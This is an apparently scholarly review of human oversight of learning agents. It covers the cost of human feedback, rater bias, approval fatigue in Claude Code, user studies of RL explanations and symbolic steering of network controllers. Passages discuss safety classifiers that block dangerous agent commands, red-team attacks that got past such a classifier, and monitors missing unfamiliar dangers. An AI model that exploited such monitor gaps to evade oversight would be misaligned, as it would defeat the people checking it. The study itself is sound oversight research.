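human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

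In Pong, a person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, and the agent made 166 observations per attempted catastrophe. At that rate, collecting 120 examples of attempts takes a little over four hours. Attempts were this frequent because the agent was still a beginner. Once it had learned to avoid catastrophes, it made about 100,000 observations per attempt, so collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, an agent might need 100 million frames to find every place where it can fall. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would have to watch for two and a half years without a break.

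Examples of dangerous decisions therefore become scarcer as the agent gets safer. If one in 100,000 of the three-service controller's decisions were dangerous, it would make about 1.7 dangerous decisions a day. Collecting 120 examples would take 69 days, even if staff reviewed every decision.

Later systems, such as HIL-SERL, learn more from each intervention. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), RLIF treats a person stepping in as a penalty, so the agent can learn even if the person's corrections are poor. ThriftyDAgger bases interventions on how unfamiliar and how risky a situation is. But most such systems still need a person to watch the robot, decide when to step in and provide the correction. *UniIntervene++* has a second learning agent decide when to step in and what correction to make, with the person as a backup. This saves human time, but the second agent, like the Road Runner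 blocker, may fail to recognise a danger it has not met before.

### Changing standards and shared biases

The mislabelled Road Runner frames were probably slips, but raters can also change their standards as they watch an agent learn. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) studied ratings that 50 people gave to agents in three games, for five or ten minutes per game. They suspected that people reward an agent for exploring at first and later penalise the same behaviour because they expect the agent to go straight for the goal. When they arranged one person's clips by visual similarity, neighbouring clips often had very different ratings, especially in the two games that involved searching. Changing standards could explain this, but so could careless rating, and clips that software measures as similar may differ in a way that mattered to the person.

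To reduce the effect of raters' changing standards, Ji and Chen compare ratings only within five-second windows, assuming that standards change little in that time. Each window contains ten ratings and yields 45 comparisons. If two ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, the software treats the clips as equally good. A second version trains a separate reward model for each person and combines their outputs by voting. In the harder games, agents trained on the resulting reward did better than agents trained on an expert-designed reward.

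Voting works well when people make independent mistakes. If each rater is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 25 about 98 per cent. But with five raters per decision, the 8,640 daily reviews cover only 1,728 decisions, or 1 per cent. If the raters share a bias, adding more of them only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such a bias in two collections of ratings for language models. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors would have largely cancelled out. The verdict depended heavily on which raters were included, though this does not show that the remaining raters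 were right.

The paper distinguishes several causes of inconsistent feedback that call for different remedies. Some people have no opinion and answer only because the form requires it, and an engineer should discard or discount those answers. Others form an opinion on the spot, so the wording or order of the questions can change it. A third group has firm opinions but interprets the questions differently, as when one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may answer consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal the misunderstanding.

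Ghafouri and colleagues accept that ratings are more reliable when the difference in quality is clear and everyone understands the criterion. Asking which recording has the shorter low-delay queue meets these conditions, but operators could disagree about which recording shares the blocks more fairly unless someone defines "fairly".

Researchers often test their methods on simulated raters, whose errors may be easier to handle than those of real people. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts a widely used set of these raters. Some answer with a degree of randomness or give the wrong answer with a fixed probability, and their errors average out. Short-sighted raters, who give more weight to the end of a clip, are more troublesome because they all make the same mistake. For example, a reallocation might lose 3 units of reward immediately and gain 0.5 in each of the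 next four steps, for a net loss of 1. A rater who gives each step half the weight of the one after it would see a gain of 0.94 and a loss of only 0.19, and would wrongly judge the reallocation to be beneficial.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review which found that fewer than half of the preference-learning algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested on anyone other than the researchers. In the paper's own test with eight people, participants often gave different ratings to runs with similar scores. Yet agents trained on human ratings and agents trained on simulated ratings differed only slightly in performance. Some of the apparent inconsistency may have been useful information, because people can care about things the score leaves out.

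### Approving actions out of habit

People who are asked to approve an agent's actions may also stop looking closely at what they approve. For example, Claude Code, a language-model agent that writes and runs software, used to ask its users by default before it ran a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue".

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. This rate alone does not show that they review carelessly, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that replaced the text of one request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per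 cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

Anthropic published these results to justify switching most users to the classifier. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. A classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053, and the article does not report how often this one blocked harmless commands in the experiment.

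People were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude presented for a whole task. Some of those rejections were surely matters of taste, but the contrast suggests that people review better when they get fewer requests and each one involves a real choice. The three-service controller would be a hard case, because a reviewer who checks a decision every ten seconds passes the fiftieth after just over eight minutes.

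### Ways to save human time and what they cost

The most common remedy is to train a model on people's judgements and use it in their place. A reward model or a blocker judges in milliseconds, so it removes both delay and scarcity. But the agent may find situations that the model misjudges, as in Road Runner. People can look for such gaps in advance. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed attacks on Anthropic's classifier, some of which were used to strengthen it. The share of all the attacks that it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. A trained model also learns the mistakes in its training labels, and people have to supply new labels as the agent's behaviour changes.

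Another remedy is to ask people only when the agent is uncertain. As an invented example, suppose the three-service controller makes 200 bad decisions a day, 150 with low confidence and 50 with high confidence. Reviewers who check the 8,640 least confident decisions may see all 150, whereas a random sample of that size would contain about 10 bad decisions. But those reviewers will never see the 50 made with high confidence. Reserving a tenth of the reviews for random checks would catch one of these about every four days.

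The requests also tend to come all at once. During an hour of unfamiliar traffic, the controller might flag all 7,200 of its decisions as uncertain, and a reviewer could answer only 360. Saunders and colleagues suggest that in some environments the software could block a doubtful action and let a person judge it later. The controller would keep its previous allocation until then. A late answer is harmless only if that allocation is safe, and in a sudden surge it may be causing the queue.

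Rules written in advance need no human time while the network runs, but they cover only the cases that someone foresaw. For example, a rule that guarantees the low-delay service at least 3 blocks does not help if a surge requires 15. Saunders and colleagues doubt for this reason that hand-written rules can prevent accidents in complicated environments. People can also write rules as carelessly as they approve requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules that let some commands run without asking for approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

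Finally, people can review decisions in batches. If an operator could judge a chart of one minute's decisions in ten seconds, reviewing all 1,440 charts from a day would take four hours. However, a bad mark for one minute would not show which of its 120 decisions deserved it, and any harm would already have happened.

To avoid that harm, Guo and colleagues recommend shadow deployment, in which the old controller runs the network while the new one only records what it would have done. People can then compare the two at leisure. But the records cover only situations that the old controller created, so if the new one would gradually build up a long queue, nobody will see how it deals with that queue. The survey therefore suggests next trying the new controller in a few cells of the live network, with software that automatically restores the old one if something goes wrong.

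### Tasks for which people are too slow

Delay is rarely a problem in two of the phases that Retzlaff and colleagues distinguish: development, when people define the task, and evaluation, when they decide whether the agent is ready. In training, it is a problem when the environment cannot be paused or slowed down. Researchers can slow down an Atari game or show people recordings, but they cannot slow down a live mobile network or a car in traffic. In deployment, people are too slow to approve or correct single actions in a near-real-time loop. They are fast enough to change a policy for the slower loop or to switch from a learned controller to an older one, if the network can tolerate a few seconds of bad decisions first.

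Scarcity of human feedback affects more tasks than delay does. It is serious whenever mistakes are rare and a single one can do great damage, even if people have weeks to look for mistakes. It matters much less when people only need to estimate how often something happens, or when a few hundred comparisons are enough to teach the agent a goal, as with a simulated backflip.

Two operators may rank the same recordings differently because one cares more about video users and the other about sensors. More time to reflect would not remove this inconsistency. The company that runs the network has to decide how much each service matters before it asks operators to rank the recordings.

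## What users can do with the explanations

Studies of explanations measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Suppose the three-service controller shows its operator a sentence with each decision, such as "The low-delay service got more blocks because its queue was growing."

- **Liking:** the operator finds the sentence clear and prefers it to a chart.
- **Trust:** the operator says they would rely on the controller, or leaves it alone when they could step in.
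- **Prediction:** the operator can say what the controller will do with new traffic.
- **Fault-finding:** the operator notices that the controller starves the sensors during surges and works out why, so that someone can fix it.

The sentence would be the same whether the service got 5 blocks or 11, so it would hardly help the operator predict the controller's actions. It would also be the same if the extra blocks came from sensors that badly needed them. After a month of reading such sentences, the operator might like the display and trust the controller more, but predict its actions no better than a colleague who had never seen the display.

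More trust is also not always better. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues that trust should match what a system can do in each situation, and notes that many studies still measure trust with a single overall rating. If the controller is reliable in ordinary traffic but poor in surges, an operator who always rates their trust in it at 4 out of 5 trusts it too much during surges.

### Text summaries and video highlights

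In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) measured both liking and a form of recognition, and the two measures gave different results. Their system, SySLLM, uses a language model to describe an agent's overall behaviour. They tested it mainly in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where an agent might have to fetch a key and unlock a door.

Simple rules first describe every observation and action in text, for example that the agent faces a locked door, has a key to its left and moves forward. The language model, GPT-4 Turbo, receives the text of 50 episodes and a description of the task. If the text is too long, the model summarises it in parts and then summarises the summaries. Because the model's wording varies, the software generates several versions, converts each into numbers that represent its meaning, and picks one at a middling distance from the average.

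To check SySLLM's summaries, the researchers had graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning watch two minutes of video of each agent and write their own. They then split all the summaries into single claims and compared them, giving half credit for partial matches. On average, SySLLM's summaries covered 84.0 per cent of the students' claims, and its own claims earned 83.9 per cent of the possible credit for matching theirs. Coverage was lowest, at 68.7 per cent, for the agent that was best at unlocking the door.

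In the user study, 192 participants each watched a two-minute video of an agent, then rated SySLLM's text explanation of the agent and a video explanation made with a version of HIGHLIGHTS, which picks clips where the choice of action matters most. The text got higher ratings on all eight questions, and 75.5 per cent of participants preferred it.

In the second task, participants saw only one kind of explanation and had to pick the agent it described from three short videos. Both groups did better than chance, with no significant difference between them for any of the three agents. For the agent that could see only nearby squares, people who had read the text were significantly more confident in their answers. Although the text was more popular, it did not measurably help people recognise the agent.

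### What a fluent summary may leave out or invent

A participant praised SySLLM's text for explaining why an agent seemed to turn random corners. The language model was given the agent's observations and actions but had no access to its network, so any reason it gave was a guess. The experts could not have caught a wrong guess, because they had only watched videos.

All the experts rejected one invented claim, that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". Another summary reportedly describes an agent jumping a gap in lava, although MiniGrid agents cannot jump and have to walk through an opening. "Jumping" may be the researchers' own shorthand. Admoni and colleagues count the claim as consistent with the data because the agent succeeded in every episode, but a success rate doesn't show how the agent succeeded.

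Summaries can also make an agent look better than it is. The summary of the best door-opening agent refers to "near-maximal" rewards, but the agent averaged 0.73 over 500 test episodes, on a scale that goes up to almost 1. It failed in 7 per cent of those episodes, and none of the three points that the paper prints about it mentions failure. An engineer looking for faults would want to start with the failed episodes.

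The rules that turn states into text also limit the summaries, because the model cannot describe what the rules leave out. If the rules for the three-service controller recorded queues only as "long" or "short", no summary could reveal that the controller changes its behaviour at 60 kilobytes. The model also has prior knowledge of the task, so it could write a plausible summary of a competent agent while making little use of the records. It does use them to some extent, as it correctly described a randomly moving agent as having no clear strategy.

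### Following a tree of unnamed features

*ReShap*, from November 2026, tests a surrogate on people. The method compresses the screen of the video game Ms. Pac-Man into 16 numbers and fits a decision tree that predicts the network's action from them. Fifty participants received the tree and some feature values, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. They answered four such questions and then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

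One question gives feature 2 as 6,187.5, feature 4 as 765.0 and feature 12 as 6,892.5. Nobody could answer it with the tree printed in *ReShap*, because that tree first tests feature 13, which the question doesn't give. The numbers do fit a tree from an earlier version of the method, which Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*. That tree tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.3, feature 4 at most 2,304.7 and feature 2 at most 6,694.6. All three conditions hold, which leads to action 7.

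The participants therefore probably used the old tree, in which case the user study did not test the surrogate that the rest of *ReShap* evaluates. Qian and colleagues had fitted the old tree to only 36 states, whereas the new one learned from every state the network visited in 1,000 episodes. The printed version of the new tree is also only three levels deep, while the fidelity and game scores come from a larger, unpruned tree.

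*ReShap* charts accuracy, response times and trust ratings but reports no averages or statistical tests. It concludes that the method preserves human comprehension and trust. However, all participants used the same kind of explanation, so the results cannot show that the tree was better than another explanation or no explanation.

Correct answers would show that people can follow the tree, which is simulatability in its narrowest sense. This hardly amounts to understanding the agent, because a participant only needs to compare three pairs of numbers and can do so without knowing what the features mean. Someone watching the game cannot see that feature 12 is 6,892.5, so the tree does not help them predict the next move from the screen. They also could not tell whether a threshold of 14,173.3 is sensible, which they would need to know to find a fault. The paper acknowledges that its features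 lack meaning.

*ReShap* also contains a tree for moon landing that would make a better test, but participants did not see it. One of its paths amounts to the rule that a lander that is falling fast and not turning to one side should fire its main engine. A reader could apply that rule to a new situation or object to it.

Such studies also count an answer as correct when it matches the surrogate, which may differ from the network. To use invented figures, if people trace a tree correctly 90 per cent of the time and the tree matches the network in 80 per cent of states, correct tracing will give them the network's action only about 72 per cent of the time. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) has a similar problem. It asks participants for the agent's next move "according to the explanation", and the distilled trees behind its explanations were only 75 to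 78 per cent accurate in two of its test environments.

### Saliency maps, reward breakdowns and selected clips

Two older experiments compared explanations more carefully, with control groups. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed 124 people without AI training 14 decisions in which an agent had to attack one of four targets in a simple strategy game. One group saw only the game, and the other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both.

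Reward bars split the value of an action by type of reward:

Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ Q꜀(*s*, *a*)

Here c is one of six types, such as damage to enemy forts or to friendly forts. A viewer can see, for instance, that the agent prefers a target because it predicts less damage to friendly forts there.

At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions. Those who had seen both reward bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither. Reward bars had a clear effect (p = 0.012), but the evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

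No group, however, got better with practice at predicting attacks. Participants had to make each prediction before they saw the explanation for that attack. In three of the 14 decisions, the people with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. Some had tried to take everything on the screen into account, when picking the weakest enemy would have given the right answer. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together.

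The agent also wrongly predicted heavy losses from harming friendly units, even when it attacked an enemy. During training it had sometimes attacked friendly units at random to explore, but it no longer did so. Only eight participants noticed this "paranoia", and all eight had seen reward bars. This is good evidence that the bars can reveal a fault that doesn't show in the agent's behaviour, though about seven in eight of the participants who saw them missed it.

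In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2021), Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested whether choosing which moments people see matters more than adding saliency maps. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards and showed 133 people short clips of each. The clips were either random or chosen by a version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids near-duplicates, and came with or without saliency maps. Participants said which of two agents played better and which objects mattered most to each agent. They gained points for correct objects and lost points for wrong ones.

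| Clips | Better agent identified (%) | Score for important objects | Satisfaction when analysing agents (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54 | 1.50 | 3.17 |
| Random, with saliency maps | 65 | 0.73 | 3.12 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 70 | 2.50 | 3.63 |
| HIGHLIGHTS, with saliency maps | 71 | 2.55 | 3.52 |

Random clips alone were almost useless for identifying the better agent, since guessing would be right half the time. Choosing the clips well helped with both tasks, although the difference between 65 and 71 per cent was not significant. Saliency maps had no significant benefit, though people who saw them with HIGHLIGHTS clips wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies (p = 0.088), as in the strategy-game experiment.

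Most participants did not mention the saliency maps when they justified their answers. One participant did not know whether an agent that looks around the whole board is better than one that concentrates on a small area. A saliency map shows what affected the agent's decision but not whether it should have, so users cannot settle that question from the map alone.

### Guessing what an agent wants

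Later research has tested more kinds of explanation, with equally discouraging results. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) used four Ms. Pac-Man agents trained with different goals: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. In the study, 100 people saw an explanation of one agent's decision at a time and had to identify that agent's goal. Each person used four types of explanation.

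| Explanation | Correct goal (%) | Ease of finding the goal (1–5) | Understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

With the sentence about the next action, people did hardly better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, yet they felt they understood it almost as well as the video. The forecast of rewards had the second-best results but the lowest ratings, so ratings alone would have misidentified the second-best explanation.

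Even when people felt very confident about an answer based on the next-action sentence, they were right only 21 per cent of the time. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people assume the network bases its decisions on the same things they would.

The agent whose goal was to lose a life is the closest example here of a faulty agent. The reward forecast was the most helpful explanation for identifying it, because only this agent's forecast included negative rewards. Even so, only 50.5 per cent of users' answers were correct.

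The participants were members of the public who spent about 14 minutes on the whole survey, and some said that the task or the explanations confused them. Engineers with time to study an agent would probably be more accurate, but a high rating from the public is still poor evidence that an explanation works.

### Objective measures

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, call on researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation as well as what they think of it. Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of the 74 papers they surveyed, and some user studies collect only opinions. Readability scores computed without users, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree, cannot replace tests of what people can do with an explanation.

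To test explanations meant for debugging, Gyevnar and Towers propose asking people to predict the agent's next action, its next intermediate goal or its overall goal, or to say what would have to change for it to act differently. Predicting the next action is easy to score, but it reveals little about whether people understand a strategy that unfolds over hundreds of steps, and it doesn't fairly test explanations that state the action. Predicting the overall goal requires several agents trained on different rewards. Intermediate goals have no agreed definition, so researchers have to label them by hand. A counterfactual explanation often contains the answer to the question about what would have to change.

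When people and agents work together, researchers can also measure how well the team performs and how often its members interfere with each other. A team can do well without using the explanation, so the experiment needs a control group that receives no explanation.

All the debugging tests check whether people can predict or describe an agent, but none requires them to find or repair a fault planted by the researchers. An operator might correctly predict that the three-service controller will give the sensors 3 blocks in every surge and never realise that the sensors need 8. Finding faults also requires knowing what the agent should do, so participants in such a test would have to know the task.

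### When explanations make people too trusting

People over-rely on a system when they accept its wrong answers. Explanations can make this worse, although they are supposed to prevent it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which people treated the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of judging each explanation by its content. It also cites a study of brain scans in which detailed, fluent reasoning from GPT-4 led people to defer to wrong recommendations. SySLLM's readers may be prone to the same mistake, since they were sometimes more confident without being more accurate.

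*Adjust for Trust* (2025) measured how people's reliance on an AI system changes with their trust in it. Over-reliance rose with trust, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.78 depending on the task, and was highest among people who rated their trust at 9 or 10. People with little trust rejected good advice. An explanation that raises everyone's trust would therefore make people less likely to reject good advice but more likely to over-rely on the system.

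*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found people deferring too readily to automated advice and four that did not. All four used experts working on tasks from their own field. Many of the nine used paid online workers with nothing at stake, and the ones among the nine that used experts and realistic tasks found much weaker effects. A network operator who is held responsible for an outage may well be more careful than a paid online worker.

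According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer much easier to check than to work out from scratch. A rule such as "queue above 60 kilobytes, give 11 blocks" makes it easy to check that the queue was above 60 kilobytes, but not that 11 blocks was the right amount or that the network was responding to the queue. The review also mentions another remedy, having people decide for themselves before they see the system's recommendation. An operator could do this with recorded decisions, but not with a controller that acts four times a second.

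Most of this evidence comes from systems that advise on single decisions. Someone who supervises a controller may see hundreds of correct actions between mistakes, which could make over-reliance worse, but these studies do not test that.

### Post-hoc explanations compared with surrogates

There is better evidence that surrogates help users predict the next action, though this evidence is indirect. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people used a policy written as a tree, as text or as a program. They predicted its actions more accurately with the tree but preferred to use the text. However, people with little computer science experience predicted best with a modified version of the text. In the strategy-game experiment, by contrast, saliency maps and reward bars did not consistently improve predictions.

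These results do not show that a surrogate would have done better in the strategy game, because the tasks and participants differed. A tree also suits a prediction test because it is a procedure for working out the action, which a saliency map was never meant to be. Moreover, a surrogate's errors lower its measured performance only if researchers compare people's answers with the network's actions.

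Post-hoc explanations are the only kind with evidence from user studies that they help people find faults. That evidence consists only of eight people who noticed a paranoid agent and the participants who recognised an agent whose goal was to lose. For readable policies, the researchers themselves found the faults in the wall-following tree and the Pong tree, so these cases do not show what an operator would find.

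None of these studies gives one group a post-hoc explanation and another a surrogate of the same network, then compares how well the groups predict the network's actions or find its faults. Researchers could run such an experiment by training a version of the three-service controller to neglect the sensors during surges. One group of network engineers would get Shapley charts, another a decision tree with named inputs, and a third only recordings of the traffic and the controller's decisions. The third group is essential because experienced engineers might find the fault from the recordings alone.

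## Combining the three approaches in one system

In a combined system, each approach would supply something the others lack. Suppose an explanation shows the operator of the three-service controller that the low-delay service keeps its 3 blocks until its queue passes 60 kilobytes. The operator thinks this is too late and writes a rule that gives the service at least 8 blocks when its queue is above 40 kilobytes. Software then checks all four decisions a second against the rule, so the operator doesn't have to keep up with the network. The explanation shows the operator what to correct, and the rule states the correction precisely.

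Any of these steps can go wrong. The controller may respond to something other than the queue, or 8 may be the wrong number. The software would apply a bad rule just as quickly, and a rule that changes 5 per cent of decisions changes 720 an hour.

Most of the evidence about such combinations comes from a few related systems for mobile networks. Claudio Fiandrino co-authored the papers on EXPLORA, SymbXRL, SIA and the tree-based verifier described below, so their results are not independent tests of the idea.

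### Explaining actions by their consequences

Because compressed inputs hide what the three-service controller responds to, EXPLORA, the system of Fiandrino and colleagues, records what happens after each action. It builds a graph in which each node is one complete action, such as allocating 36, 3 and 11 blocks to the three services and setting a scheduling rule for each. The node also stores the bitrates, packet counts and queues that followed whenever the controller took that action. An arrow joins each action to the next.

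The software then checks whether the controller changed the blocks, the scheduling rules, both or neither at each step. The controller changed both about half the time and neither about 5 per cent of the time. A small decision tree relates these changes to the measurements. In the version that favours high-speed data, bitrate tended to hold steady when the controller changed only the scheduling rules, and to fall when it changed only the blocks. An operator can therefore see which part of a two-part action is associated with each effect. EXPLORA took 2.3 seconds on average to produce its explanations, while computing Shapley values took 26 hours.

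The graph records the consequences of the agent's actions, not its reasons for taking them. Fiandrino and colleagues write that the agent changes the blocks "to reduce the throughput", but the graph shows only that throughput fell afterwards.

EXPLORA also uses the graph to replace actions. If the controller picks an action whose average reward is below the average of the last 10 or 20 steps, the software looks up which actions have previously followed the last action and takes the one with the highest average reward. A variant takes the one with the highest bitrate instead. Steering raised the median bitrate by 4 per cent and the bitrate at the tail of the distribution by 10 per cent.

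Another variant deliberately picks actions with a lower expected reward. It shortened the longest low-delay queues, even though the reward is supposed to fall when those queues grow. If operators can get shorter queues by accepting less reward, the reward is probably a poor measure of what they want.

EXPLORA's rule compares these average rewards without accounting for differences in traffic. The comparison can mislead because the controller chooses its actions according to the traffic. Suppose it uses action A in quiet periods and earns 10, and uses action B in surges and earns 6. Action A looks better, but perhaps only because quiet periods are easier. The software might then replace B with A during a surge, when A could earn only 2.

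*Enhancing AI Transparency* (Mhatre, Adelantado and colleagues, 2025) extends EXPLORA to consider bitrate and delay together. Its rule checks that some earlier action had a better bitrate than the present one and that some earlier action, possibly a different one, had a better delay score, then picks one of the two. Suppose the present action scores 5 on both measures, one alternative scores 8 for bitrate and 2 for delay, and another scores 3 for bitrate and 9 for delay. Both checks succeed, but either replacement makes one of the measures worse, so a rule that looks precise can still fail to express what was intended.

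### Rules written in quartiles

SymbXRL, developed by Duttagupta and colleagues, uses inc(queue, Q4) to represent a queue that has grown and is now in the top quarter of its range. The software estimates the boundaries between the quarters as data arrive. It also sorts block allocations into size bands and represents each action as a rise, a fall or no change between bands.

This makes the graph much smaller. For the three-service controller, Duttagupta and colleagues count 180 nodes, compared with 31,752 for EXPLORA. The larger figure is the maximum size the graph could reach, and no one had to read a graph that large. It comes from multiplying the 1,176 ways to divide 50 blocks among three services, with at least one block each, by the 27 combinations of scheduling rules.

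The smaller figure counts the terms for each service separately. The blocks that one service gains must come from another, and a separate graph for each service does not show which one lost them. Part of the saving therefore comes from leaving out the relation between services. (The categories in the paper's own table would give 135 nodes, not 180, but either number is small.)

The researchers tested steering on their other controller, which schedules seven users of an antenna system. Its symbolic graph has 75 nodes, while EXPLORA's would have 128, so the gain in reward and the much larger reduction in graph size come from different controllers.

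To steer this controller, the software finds earlier states with similar symbols and uses the action that earned the most reward there. Because it compares states, it is less exposed than EXPLORA to the problem of actions A and B. Over ten test episodes, steering raised total reward by a median of 11.76 per cent. METIS, an earlier system that copies a controller into a decision tree, raised it by 0.07 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to METIS, because a tree that copies a policy accurately should earn about the same reward as the policy. But it shows that a readable copy improves reward very little unless something else corrects the policy's mistakes.

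Steering also let a controller trained for 68 episodes catch up during the test with one fully trained for 205. Stopping at 68 episodes would have saved 13 hours and 41 minutes of training.

However, the software chooses replacements by their reward in a single step. The three-block move looks like a mistake by this measure because its benefit comes only over the next four steps. Replacing it would undo what the controller had learned about delayed reward. Choosing by immediate reward worked well enough in the antenna test, where total reward rose, but it could fail in tasks where queues build up over time.

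The test closest to an operator's use of the system banned serving user 6 for about 500 steps and compared two ways to enforce the ban. Deleting user 6 from each action made total reward fall quickly relative to the unaided controller, because the antenna then served one user fewer. The other method used SymbXRL to search similar states for actions in which the controller had left out user 6, and reused the most rewarding one. This raised total reward above that of the unaided controller.

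The ban may have limited the rise. SymbXRL improves the controller even without a ban, so measuring the ban's effect would require comparing SymbXRL's results with and without it. SymbXRL also relies on the controller's past actions. If the controller had always served user 6 in similar states, SymbXRL would have no permitted action to reuse and would need an ordinary shield to guarantee the ban.

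No network operator took part in these tests. The researchers chose the user and wrote the rule themselves, so the results show that software can carry out such a rule, but they don't show that an operator can read the graph and find the right rule.

Although the graph has few nodes, it may be hard to read, because the symbols hide more than the differences between queues in the same quarter. They can hide short peaks, since the software averages ten readings before it assigns a quarter, and nine readings of 10 kilobytes and one of 110 have the same average as ten readings of 20. For the antenna controller, the software averages over groups of users, so the average can hide one badly served user among well-served neighbours. The boundaries between quarters can also move. If traffic grows during the day, a queue of 60 kilobytes may be in the top quarter in the morning and the second quarter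 by evening, so a rule about the top quarter then applies to different queues, although nobody has edited it.

Duttagupta and colleagues acknowledge that the categories lose detail and say that a well-chosen purpose for the explanation can limit the loss. This helps if the operator knows in advance which distinctions matter, but an operator looking for an unknown fault does not know which ones will.

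### Separating the present from the forecast

Some newer controllers also receive forecasts, such as the bandwidth expected over the next few seconds. An operator may want to know whether the controller cut the video bitrate because the connection was bad or because it was about to get worse. In *SIA*, Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by adding a trend to each symbol. Suppose throughput has risen from 12.3 to 15.7 Mbit/s, which is high by recent standards, but is forecast to fall by about 1.7 Mbit/s per step. The symbol becomes inc(throughput, High, Dropping).

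SIA keeps one graph per measurement, with at most 45 nodes, and uses it to score how much each measurement influenced a decision:

score of measurement k = D(Pₖ ‖ P̄) × δ

For each action, Pₖ is the share of times the controller took it when measurement k had its current symbol. P̄ is the average of Pₖ over all measurements. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The factor δ is largest when the controller takes the action it took most often when the measurement had that symbol.

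Computing the scores takes 0.65 milliseconds, compared with 141 for SHAP, so an explanation can accompany every decision. Each score uses only past records to measure how far one measurement differs from the others, so an important measurement can still score low. Suppose the controller gave more blocks 90 per cent of the time when the queue had its present symbol, and 50 per cent of the time when the bitrate had its present symbol. The average is 70 per cent, and the scores, which are divergences from that average, are about 0.12 for the queue and 0.09 for the bitrate. If both figures had been 90 per cent, both scores would have been zero, even though both measurements were strongly associated with the same action. The scores also do not test what the network would do if a measurement changed.

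Jabbari and colleagues nevertheless used SIA's other charts to look for design faults. One agent, which chose the bitrate of a video, received bandwidth as three past values, the present value and four forecasts, but throughput as seven past values and the present one. Its decisions were most closely related to throughput two steps earlier, and they suspected that the mismatched formats caused this. They then gave both inputs seven past values, the present value and four forecasts. The redesigned agent's average bitrate was 9 per cent above that of an agent without forecasts, compared with 1.8 per cent for the original design.

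Here, an explanation led to a useful repair, but the gain does not confirm the diagnosis. The new agent also received forecasts of throughput and delay that the old one lacked, and the researchers used a different forecasting model. Any of these changes could have contributed to the gain.

SIA can also correct actions without a person. For each measurement with a forecast, it finds the past action with the highest average reward for the expected change, such as a short queue becoming long. If this reward is sufficiently higher than that of the controller's chosen action, SIA replaces the chosen action. This raised reward by 25.7 per cent for the three-service controller, compared with 1.8 per cent for EXPLORA, and by 12 per cent for the antenna controller. Each check took about a third of a millisecond.

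The printed procedure has two weaknesses. First, it scores the alternative by its past results when the forecast change occurred, but scores the controller's action by its past results for the present symbol, whatever change followed. Suppose the controller's action earns 8 when the queue is about to shrink and 4 when it is about to grow, and both happen equally often, so its average is 6. If the queue is about to shrink and the alternative has earned 7 in that situation, the software compares 7 with 6 and replaces the controller's action, even though that action earns 8 when the queue is about to shrink.

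The procedure also gives an action a reward of zero if it has no record for the current symbol. Where rewards are positive, almost any familiar action then scores higher than a new one, even when the controller has correctly chosen the new action for an unusual situation. Similarly, EXPLORA's controller tried new actions less often under steering and used the recommended replacements more. A growing share of the recorded evidence then concerns actions the software already prefers.

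The large gains suggest that these mistakes were too rare to cancel the benefits in the tests. But the mistakes would be hard to notice in operation, because the explanations and the replacements come from the same graphs. An operator who checked a bad replacement against SIA's explanation could find that the two agreed.

### Checking a controller with a tree

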